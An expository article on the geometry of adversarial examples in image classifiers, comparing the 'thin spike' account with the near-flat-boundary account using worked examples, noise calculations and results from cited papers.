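# Adversarial Examples as Thin Spikes in a Classifier's Decision Surface, and What Smoothness Means for Robustness

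## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a copy of an input, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that a machine-learning classifier mislabels despite labeling the original correctly. The best-known cases are photographs, but inaudible changes to sound recordings can have the same effect. Research on the subject began in computer security. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Battista Biggio and colleagues treated the evasion of a classifier as a minimization problem, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers in 2013 and coined the name.

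Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One explanation is that the regions where the classifier is wrong form thin spikes that reach close to correctly classified inputs, so smoothing the classifier should remove them. The main competing explanation is that the boundary between one label and the next is nearly flat and lies very close to those inputs. Both explanations are geometric, and discussing them requires a few terms.

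### Scores, regions and boundaries

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image. Each image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per number. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 dimensions. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each number to run from 0 to 1, so switching a pixel in a greyscale image from black to white is a change of size 1.

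The network computes a continuous score function that gives each class a number, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number. A last step called the softmax usually turns the raw scores (the "logits") into positive numbers that add up to one, which can be treated as probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

An image made of two grey pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, can be drawn as a point in a square with sides of length 1. Suppose an image counts as bright if x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, and dark otherwise. A trained classifier might approximate this rule with a score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ for "bright" and a constant score of 3.5 for "dark".

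The line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.5 is the decision boundary, where the top two scores are equal. It cuts the square into two decision regions, each containing all the inputs that the classifier gives a particular label. The true dividing line, x₁ + x₂ = 1, runs from corner to corner and crosses the decision boundary in the middle of the square at an angle of about 8 degrees. The two narrow wedges between the lines form the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.

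The image (0.6, 0.5) is bright, and the classifier labels it correctly, with a score of 3.8 for "bright" and 3.5 for "dark". The margin is the gap between the highest and second highest scores, here 0.3. As the image moves towards the boundary, the margin shrinks continuously to zero, and then the label jumps. The shortest path to the boundary darkens the pixels in the proportion 3 to 4, because the "bright" score falls fastest in that direction, by 5 for each unit of distance. The boundary is therefore 0.3/5 = 0.06 away, at (0.564, 0.452). These pixel values add up to 1.016, so the image there is still bright. Slightly past that point, the classifier outputs "dark", and the image is an adversarial example. This 0.06 is the original image's adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong.

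If the image keeps moving in the same direction, the classifier becomes right again at a distance of about 0.071, where the image actually turns dark. This complication rarely matters with photographs, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog takes a visible change. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, assume that a corrupted copy keeps the correct label of its original, and they note that this assumption is common. Under this assumption, the error region near a correctly classified image is everything on the wrong side of the boundary, and the adversarial distance is the distance to the boundary.

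Definitions of robustness differ slightly. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines robustness at a point as the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's label, whether or not that label was correct. Researchers can estimate this on unlabelled images because it doesn't depend on the correct label. For an image the classifier already gets wrong, robustness by this definition is positive, even though the distance to the nearest error is zero.

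### Measuring a change, and scoring a classifier

The figure of 0.06 is a straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each entry. This is called the ℓ2 norm. The other common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single entry, however many entries change. The points within a given ℓ2 distance of an image in the square form a disc, while those within a given ℓ∞ distance form a smaller square centred on the image. For the image (0.6, 0.5), the ℓ∞ adversarial distance is about 0.043, because darkening both pixels by that much lowers the "bright" score by 7 × 0.043, or 0.3.

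When an image has thousands of entries, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can order changes by size very differently. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives 8/255, about 0.031, as the most common ℓ∞ limit for work on CIFAR. Changing all 3,072 entries by this limit gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Changing one colour value of one pixel from zero to its maximum gives an ℓ2 length of only 1, but an ℓ∞ length about 32 times the limit. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little without a norm and a size. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human eyesight. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in both norms, though hardly anyone would notice it.

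Robust accuracy uses these distances to score the whole classifier. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change up to a fixed size ε. With ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. An input lowers robust accuracy if the classifier mislabels it, or if the classifier labels it correctly but the decision boundary passes within ε of it. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) distinguishes these two cases.

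Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, because nobody can try every change. A stronger attack might succeed where another failed, so accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound is the share of inputs for which someone can prove that no change up to ε alters the label. Some of these proofs rely on limits on how steeply the classifier's scores can change.

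### Finding adversarial examples and training against them

To find an adversarial example, an attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that grows as the scores favour the correct class less, and the gradient lists how fast it changes with each entry of the input. Moving every entry one small step in the direction that raises the loss is often enough to change the label. A stronger search repeats the step many times, and after each one moves the image back within the allowed distance if it has gone outside.

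Adversarial training runs that search during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it as a minimum over a maximum in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The inner step looks for the change, within the allowed distance, that most raises the loss on a training image. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the changed image instead of the original, and the two steps alternate until training ends. Their early CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% when a twenty-step search could change each entry by up to 8/255.

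Mądry and colleagues illustrate the aim with a drawing much like the two-pixel square. A straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through some of the small ℓ∞ squares around them. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend. The procedure pushes the boundary toward such a shape but doesn't guarantee it, because the inner search only approximates the worst change. Brau and colleagues point out that training actually minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss.

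### Random noise in many dimensions

Adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. *Persistent Classification* (2024) remarks that even where adversarial examples often occur, most perturbations may not produce one. Researchers compare adversarial changes with Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number to each of the d entries of an input. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

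The length of this noise is almost the same every time. Its squared length is a sum of d independent squares that average σ² each. With so many terms, those above and below the average nearly cancel out, so the sum is about dσ² and the length is about σ√d. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show that for any fraction t below 1, the squared length differs from dσ² by tdσ² or more with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/8). For CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2, that is less than one in a million. Nearly all noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and practically none lie close to it. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) presents this fact as the Gaussian Annulus Theorem.

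The component of the noise along any one fixed direction is far smaller than its total length. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so its component along any line has the same distribution as a single entry, which is normal with standard deviation σ, however large d is. Ford and colleagues calculate a length of about 5.54 for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1. The same noise moves the image only about 0.1 towards any point chosen beforehand, some 55 times less. The rest of the length is spread over the other 3,071 perpendicular directions. Bandeira and colleagues note more generally that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. A drawing on paper doesn't show this difference, because in two dimensions the length σ√2 is hardly more than σ.

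Calculations about one direction use the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. For any number t, Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t. It increases from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0.

| t | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(t) | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.977 |

The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to t. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an input, only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary determines whether a noisy copy crosses it, and the probability of crossing is Φ(−r/σ). For the image (0.6, 0.5), whose boundary is 0.06 away, a noisy copy with σ = 0.03 crosses with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The formula does not depend on the dimension d, so a flat boundary at the same distance in 3,072 dimensions would give the same 2.3%, even though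 the typical noisy copy would be 1.66 away from the original instead of about 0.04.

### Two meanings of "decision surface"

Writers use "decision surface" for two objects. In the older sense, it means the decision boundary, which is a surface inside the space of inputs. This boundary is a line in the two-pixel square and a 3,071-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10.

In the other sense, a decision surface is a graph above the input space whose height at each point is a score or a loss. Above the two-pixel square, the score for "dark" is a level sheet at height 3.5, and the score for "bright" is a tilted sheet that passes through it. The sheets cross along a line, and the decision boundary is that line projected straight down onto the square.

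*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses the phrase in this second sense. It contrasts its score-based graph with the graph of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, and criticizes the loss graph because the boundary is not visible on it. In the two-pixel example, the loss is 0.554 at the image (0.6, 0.5) and 0.693 at the boundary, and it keeps rising smoothly past the boundary. With ten classes, the loss also varies along the boundary.

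A "spike", in the first sense, is a long, thin part of the error region in the input space. "Smooth" belongs to the second sense and describes a graph whose height or slope changes slowly as the input moves. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. This also fits the second sense, because it smooths the share of votes that each class receives.

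The two are only loosely connected. A narrow ridge where a wrong score rises above the right one does leave a spike in the error region underneath. But multiplying both scores of the two-pixel classifier by 100 makes the sheets cross a hundred times more steeply without changing any label or adversarial distance. The original scores also have no curvature, and so no ridges, yet the image (0.6, 0.5) has an adversarial example just over 0.06 away.

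## What it means for an error region to be a thin spike

The idea of thin spikes comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network output that label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Finding the exact solution is generally infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until the label changed. A change found this way may be larger than necessary, so its length is only an upper limit on the adversarial distance.

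The search succeeded on every image they tried. They ran it on small networks for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each), on AlexNet (a classifier of photographs), and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. They measured each change by its distortion, which is its ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For MNIST that root is 28. Distortion has the same scale as the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise, so the two are easy to compare.

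One of the MNIST networks, FC100-100-10, has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. It classified all of its training images correctly and misclassified 1.64% of test images. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, which is nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the training images. Noise also had little effect on test images. A network of the same design, trained on half of the digits, misclassified 2% of clean test images and 2.6% of those with the same level of noise.

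Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image rarely finds. They offered this as a possible explanation for how a network can do well on new images yet fail on near-copies of them. If the pockets are improbable enough, a test set will almost never contain a point from one, but if they are also dense, "much like the rational numbers", almost every test image will have one nearby. They added that they didn't know how often such inputs occur.

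Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into a classifier in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. It labels a number "+" if the number is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "−" otherwise. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability one, so the classifier sorts positive from negative numbers perfectly. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. They object that nothing explains why a trained network would come to resemble this rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, without describing a process that would create the pockets.

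The analogy can't be literally true of a neural network either. The scores are continuous, so if a wrong score is higher than the right one at some point, it is higher throughout a small ball around that point, whereas the rational numbers contain no such ball. A finite network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, also divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, each with a single label. If the wrong pieces came arbitrarily close to every point, they would fill the space, and the network would be wrong almost everywhere. "Dense" can therefore only mean that most images have an error within some short distance.

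A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University raised similar doubts, according to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set without any effect on its error rate, and the speaker replied that proving such a set exists would be hard. David Choi suggested that, even without pockets, most inputs may be close to some decision boundary, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface.

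### Close, rarely hit and narrow

Choi's suggestion and the pocket theory both predict errors that are nearby but hard to hit by chance. Telling them apart requires splitting "thin spike" into three conditions. The region is close if a change too small for a person to notice moves the input into it. It is rarely hit if Gaussian noise added to the input, at a stated σ, seldom lands in it. It is narrow if a short step from inside the region leads out of it in many directions perpendicular to the shortest path from the input.

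An error region can be close to an input and rarely hit by random noise without being narrow. For FC100-100-10, the average adversarial distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 0.058 × 28, or about 1.62. The noise had σ = 0.1, so the average adversarial example was about 16 standard deviations away. If the boundary were perfectly flat at that distance, a noisy copy would cross it with probability Φ(−16), which is less than one in 10⁵⁰. Tanay and Griffin likewise note that in high dimensions, random changes rarely cross a flat boundary, even a very close one.

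Szegedy and colleagues also tested linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers and cannot have spikes. In a linear classifier, a given wrong class scores higher than the right one everywhere on one side of a plane. The error region is a union of such half-spaces, so no part of it is narrow. One of these classifiers fell to 0% accuracy under adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same distortion as for FC100-100-10. With noise of 0.1, its error rate was 5.0%, no higher than the 6.7% on its clean training images. The contrast between adversarial changes and noise is therefore no evidence for pockets.

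The results under stronger noise are slight evidence against thin spikes, which would make errors rarer than a flat boundary would. At σ = 0.3, a flat boundary 1.62 away would be 5.4 standard deviations off, and noise would cross it about three times in a hundred million, but FC100-100-10 had an error rate of 5%. Some images surely had boundaries much closer than the average, which may account for the difference.

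Narrowness matters when noise could easily reach the region but misses it. Suppose the error region is a bar that begins at distance σ from the input. Along the direction of the shortest path, the bar continues indefinitely. In each of 20 other perpendicular directions it extends only σ to either side, and in all remaining directions it has no limits. A noisy copy lands in the bar if its component along the path is more than σ, which has probability 0.159, and if each of the 20 other components is between −σ and σ, which has probability 0.683 each. The components are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

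0.159 × 0.683²⁰ ≈ 0.00008

At an adversarial distance of σ, 15.9% of noisy copies would cross a flat boundary, but only about one in 13,000 would land in the bar. If the bar were narrow in only one direction, 10.8% would land in it, and if it were narrow in ten, 0.35% would. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 directions perpendicular to the path, so a region can be narrow in fewer than one percent of them and noisy copies will still almost never land in it.

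Weaker noise can also hit the bar more often. If the noise is half as strong and the bar stays where it is, a flat boundary's share falls from 15.9% to 2.3%, as expected, but the bar's share rises from 0.008% to about 0.9% because the weaker noise no longer overshoots its sides. With even weaker noise, the bar's share falls again. Saying that a spike is rarely hit therefore means little without the size of the noise, and testing at a single noise level can miss a spike that testing at another would reveal.

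The table compares several shapes in 3,072 dimensions, with distances in units of the noise's standard deviation.

| Error region | Distance to the input | Share of noisy copies inside | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond a plane | σ | 15.9% | No |
| Everything beyond a plane | 5σ | 0.00003% | No |
| Bar with one narrow direction | σ | 10.8% | In one direction |
| Bar with 20 narrow directions | σ | 0.008% | In 20 directions |
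| Ball of radius σ | 100σ | Practically 0 | In every direction |
| Ball of radius 100σ | σ | Practically 0 | Not in any single direction |

The small ball is narrow and rarely hit, but it is too far away to harm this input. The large ball extends 14σ to either side at a depth of σ inside its surface, which is too wide to call a spike. Noise still misses it because its surface curves slightly in every direction, which has the same effect as a sharp limit in a few directions. A typical noisy copy moves about 55σ sideways, and over that distance the surface curves away so far that the noise component along the path would have to be about 18σ, instead of σ, for the copy to land inside the ball.

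A useful test for a given input is to measure the adversarial distance r, choose σ close to r, and compare the share of errors under noise with Φ(−r/σ). If the share is far below that value, the error region must narrow or curve away from the input. If it is about equal, a flat boundary is enough to explain both r and the share of errors.

### Islands around mislabelled training points

Fitting mislabelled training data is at least one good answer to Tanay and Griffin's question about a mechanism. Datasets contain mistakes, and training often continues until the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, which statisticians call interpolation. A network that interpolates must output the wrong label at each mislabelled training point and, because its scores are continuous, in some small region around it. If the network classifies the surrounding inputs correctly, that region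 is an isolated area of error.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) works out the size of such islands for a simple method. In two dimensions, the method joins the training points into triangles. Each corner's value is its label, 0 or 1, and the score at a point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the three corner values. The classifier outputs 1 where the score is above one half.

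Suppose the correct label is 0 throughout a triangle, but one corner is mislabelled 1. The classifier is wrong wherever that corner has more than half of the weight. This region is a half-size copy of the triangle and takes up a quarter of its area. In d dimensions, the triangle becomes a simplex with d + 1 corners, and the half-size copy takes up 1/2ᵈ of its volume. In 20 dimensions that is about one part in a million, yet the region reaches halfway along every edge from the mislabelled corner. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, also makes errors that reach halfway, but they take up about 1/d of the simplex, or 5% in 20 dimensions. Two methods can thus make errors equally close to the training data, even though a random input is far more likely to land in one method's error region than in the other's.

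Belkin and colleagues also proved that the comparison with the rational numbers holds in the limit of infinite data. They assume that every training point has some chance of being mislabelled, that the classifier interpolates, and that its disagreement with the best possible classifier shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The total probability of the islands then goes to zero, but for any distance ε, a large enough training set puts an island within 2ε of every input. The proof covers the input space with finitely many balls of radius ε. With enough data, each ball contains at least one mislabelled training point, and because the classifier reproduces the wrong label there, every input in the ball has an error within 2ε.

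### How much data the islands need

The weak point of that proof is the number of balls, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version for finite training sets. They assume that a limited number of balls of radius ρ contain a large share of the data, each ball has roughly the same share, and all the points in a ball belong to one class. Once the training set is large enough to put a wrong label in every ball, any classifier that fits every training label has an adversarial example within 2ρ of every point in the balls. Suppose 100 balls contain 90% of the data in equal shares and 1% of labels are wrong. By their formula, about 102,000 training points are enough, with 99% probability, to make at least 90% of inputs vulnerable.

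Real images may not cluster this way. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) dropped the assumption that each ball contains a single class and proved that any interpolating classifier is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs once the training set is large enough. Up to a logarithmic factor, the required number of training points is proportional to the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the data, divided by the share of wrong labels. They roughly estimate that MNIST would require 10⁷⁸⁴ images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. In experiments, however, label noise has a strong effect with 50,000 images.

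No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider data spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, with 1.01ᵈ training points, or about 19 trillion for d = 3,072. Even then, some classifier fits every wrong label and is still robust at almost every new input. It gives the wrong label only in a tiny region around each mislabelled point, and new inputs practically never come near one, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost all far apart. Error regions can therefore be narrow and rarely hit without being close to ordinary inputs. For memorized errors to threaten ordinary inputs, either the data must be more concentrated than this or the regions must extend much further than fitting the labels requires.

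Paleka and Sanyal checked against CIFAR-10 results whether the data could be concentrated. Raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 70% reduced the change needed for 80% adversarial error from 0.004 to 0.001. If small islands scattered through k-dimensional data were the cause, a fourfold drop in distance would require about 4ᵏ times as many islands. The number of wrong labels rose sevenfold, so k would be about 1.4, but photographs surely vary in more than two ways.

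### What happens when networks memorize wrong labels

In experiments, memorizing wrong labels does make networks more vulnerable. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network to fit every label. With enough noise, the adversarial error rose sharply over a range of flip rates while the test error stayed near zero. With very little noise, the copies were so alike that the network couldn't memorize the flipped labels, and both errors stayed low.

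They also plotted the activations just before the network's last layer. The adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training points from the same true class. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, there were far fewer adversarial examples. This timing is good evidence that memorization caused the vulnerability. The clustering is weaker evidence for islands in the space of images, because inputs that the network gives the same label tend to end up close together in the last layers even when the images themselves are far apart.

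Adversarial training seems to avoid some of this memorization. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But roughly 8,100 of the random labels would have been wrong, since MNIST has ten classes, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

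Someone with control over the training labels could also plant islands on purpose, without lowering test accuracy, as Sanyal and colleagues warn.

Wrong labels can make a model vulnerable without creating islands. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, so its graph is a tilted plane with no spikes. When the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, the model can still fit noisy training values exactly. It does this with large weights in directions where the data barely vary, so these weights hardly affect predictions on ordinary new inputs. But an attacker can push an input in those directions, and a push of length α changes the prediction by up to α times the length of the weight vector.

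Under their conditions, and with noise above a certain level, the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, while the error under attack grows without limit for any fixed α. Without noise, the model stays robust. They proved parallel results for an approximation to wide two-layer networks. Label noise clearly causes the vulnerability in this setting, and it does so by producing a steep slope. Finding more adversarial examples after adding wrong labels therefore isn't enough alone to show whether the labels created islands or steep slopes.

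Paleka and Sanyal describe a third shape. In their example, all the data lie along a line in a plane, and the classifier fits each mislabelled point with a T-shaped region. The stem touches the line at the mislabelled point, and the wide bar runs parallel to the line just above it. Along the line, the error is only a tiny gap, so new data rarely fall in it. But an attacker can get any correctly labelled point under the bar misclassified by pushing it slightly upwards. The error region is therefore close to the data but wide where the attack enters it. They use the T to illustrate how a learning method's preference for broad regions can magnify the harm from a few wrong labels, and don't claim that trained networks contain exactly this shape.

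### Do ordinary networks make spikes at all?

Theory gives some reason to think that standard networks are too smooth for thin spikes. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) examines when a regression model can fit noisy values exactly and still predict well, with the number of dimensions fixed and the training set growing. Fitting a noisy value pulls the prediction away from the truth in a neighbourhood of that training point. If the function is about as smooth as the smoothest one that fits the data, each neighbourhood takes up roughly 1/n of the space, where n is the number of training points. Together the neighbourhoods fill a constant share of the space, so the error does not vanish as n grows. To be harmless, the disturbances must be much narrower than the gaps between training points, which requires very steep slopes.

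Haas and colleagues proved that very wide ReLU networks, when approximated as kernel methods, don't produce such narrow disturbances. They then added a tiny, rapid sine wave to the ReLU activation function. On 15 noisy points around a circle, an ordinary two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units fitted the points with broad bends and predicted poorly between them. The altered network fitted them with sharp spikes and predicted almost as well as possible.

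This result concerns regression in few dimensions, and Haas and colleagues draw no conclusion about adversarial examples. Fitting noise harmlessly is also easier in classification, and in high dimensions kernel methods are known to split into a smooth part and a spiky part. Still, a standard network in their setting formed thin spikes only after a deliberate change, which counts against the assumption that any network that memorizes noise must be full of them.

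Label noise seems to explain only a modest part of the vulnerability of ordinary networks. Sanyal and colleagues note that classifiers are in practice much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. Paleka and Sanyal tested realistic mistakes by training networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. The resulting network was almost as robust as one trained on the standard labels, while the same share of wrong labels placed at random reduced robustness more. Human mistakes mostly affect unusual images, which have few others near them, so a region of wrong predictions around one affects little else. The far rarer mistakes in the standard labels are therefore unlikely to account for much of the vulnerability that remains.

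Szegedy and colleagues had already found another problem for this explanation. They split MNIST's training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial changes computed for the first network fooled the second on only 5.9% of test images, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. But when they scaled each change up to a distortion of 0.1, keeping its direction, it still fooled the first network every time and fooled the second 43% of the time, while noise of that size caused errors in the second only 2.7% of the time. If the error regions were small and isolated, the larger changes could easily have overshot them. The two networks also had no training images in common, so they couldn't have memorized the same wrong labels.

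## The rival account: a flat boundary that lies close by

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. This contradicted Szegedy's earlier paper, which described pockets of error and blamed the networks' strong nonlinearity. On the 2014 account, the error region near an image looks like everything on the far side of a plane, and the plane is so close that a change too small to notice can carry the image across it.

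### Small changes that add up

The argument starts with a linear score, which multiplies each entry of the input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the vector of weights, adding η to the input changes the score by w·η, whatever the input is. If no entry may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to move every entry by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n entries with an average absolute weight of m.

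The ℓ∞ size of this change is ε for any number of entries n, but the shift in the score grows with n. With ε = 0.01 and an average absolute weight of 1, the score shifts by 1 for a 100-entry input and by about 31 for a CIFAR-10 image. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when other patterns in the image are much stronger. A good classifier should ignore changes this faint. An 8-bit image file already discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so such differences give the classifier no information about the scene.

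Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by pointing out that engineers deliberately make networks behave linearly, because this makes training easier. ReLU units are linear wherever they are active. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with curved activation functions usually operate in the part of the curve that is almost straight.

If networks are that linear, an attacker shouldn't need a long search. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every entry by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, this step is exactly the worst possible change of that size. A logistic model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25. With the same step size, a maxout network for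 all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

A step of 0.25 is large. On a 784-pixel digit, its ℓ2 length is 0.25 × 28 = 7, more than four times the average of 1.62 that Szegedy and colleagues needed for FC100-100-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the size by arguing that each pixel of these digits is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered images. But testing a step this long gives little information about the shape of the error region right next to the image.

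The crudeness of the step is better evidence that the region is broad. Keeping only the signs of the gradient's entries rotates it by about 37 degrees if the entries are normally distributed. A step of length 7 in the new direction ends about 4.2 from the line along the original gradient. If the errors occupied only a narrow region around that line, the step would usually miss them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε to move a picture of a 4 forwards and backwards along the attack direction. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They concluded that adversarial examples occur in continuous stretches, "not in fine pockets". This is evidence against small isolated islands, but weaker evidence against spikes, because a single line through the error region can show its length but not its width. The bar from the previous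 section, for example, is narrow in 20 directions but also continues indefinitely along the line of attack.

Another of their experiments tested whether the errors are quirks of individual networks, which averaging would cancel out. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random choices during training, and averaged their predictions. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of images attacked with ε = 0.25, and 87.9% when they aimed the attack at just one of the twelve. Random quirks can't explain these error rates, but memorized labels might, since all twelve networks trained on the same images and could have formed islands around the same mistakes.

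The linear account also predicts that a strongly nonlinear model should resist adversarial examples better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores are high only near certain stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier, and its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They describe RBF networks as resistant because of this low confidence, though it doesn't help a user who sees only the label. When they tried to build deeper networks from similar units, every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data poorly.

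### Why random noise misses a flat boundary

Random noise rarely crosses a flat boundary, even when the noise is much longer than the adversarial change. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at distance ρ from a perfectly flat boundary, and each of its 3,072 entries receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ/3. The length of the noise is about (ρ/3) × √3072, or 18ρ, but the probability that it crosses the boundary and flips the label is only Φ(−3) = 0.00135, or about once in 740 draws, even though the error region fills half of the space.

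The same geometry determines how far an image must move in a random direction to reach the boundary. The distance along a line is ρ divided by the cosine of the angle between the line and the shortest path. For a random line in d dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, so the distance is about √d times ρ, or roughly 55ρ for CIFAR-10.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to curved boundaries and to attackers who can choose a change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. If the boundary's curvature is small enough, the shortest change in that subspace that fools the classifier is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. More exactly, the ratio lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), multiplied by correction factors that depend on m and on how certain the bound should be. For CIFAR-10, an attacker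 confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions would need a change only about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, or about three times as long with 10% of the dimensions.

The theorem requires the boundary to have low curvature, so it doesn't cover a narrow spike, whose boundary bends sharply. A random line might never enter such a spike. If the boundary is nearly flat, random changes should need to be about √d times longer than adversarial ones, so finding this ratio doesn't support the spike account.

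Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, call the contrast between adversarial and random changes the "paradox of apparent stability". They consider noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around an image, with a flat boundary at distance ρ. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ρ²/R²)^(d/2)

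For d = 3,072 and noise ten times the adversarial distance (R = 10ρ), that is about one in ten million.

They then tested real networks. They split three image collections into two-class problems and trained a separate convolutional network on each problem. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used existing networks. For each image, they first looked for an adversarial change by moving along the gradient of the loss. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long, and counted the network as fooled on that image if any of them changed its label. The table gives their results on test images. The first three rows show medians over the two-class problems.

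| Images | Accuracy | Open to attack | Fooled by noise, 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

Noise fooled far fewer images than the attack did, as the theorem predicts, but many more than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. By the formula, 2,000 random changes at ten times the adversarial distance should fool at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they fooled two in five. The attack searched in only one direction, so the true boundary may often have been closer than measured. Noise that strong may also have reached errors in different directions. In either case, a single thin spike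 at the measured distance would have had the opposite effect, with noise fooling fewer images than it would with a flat boundary.

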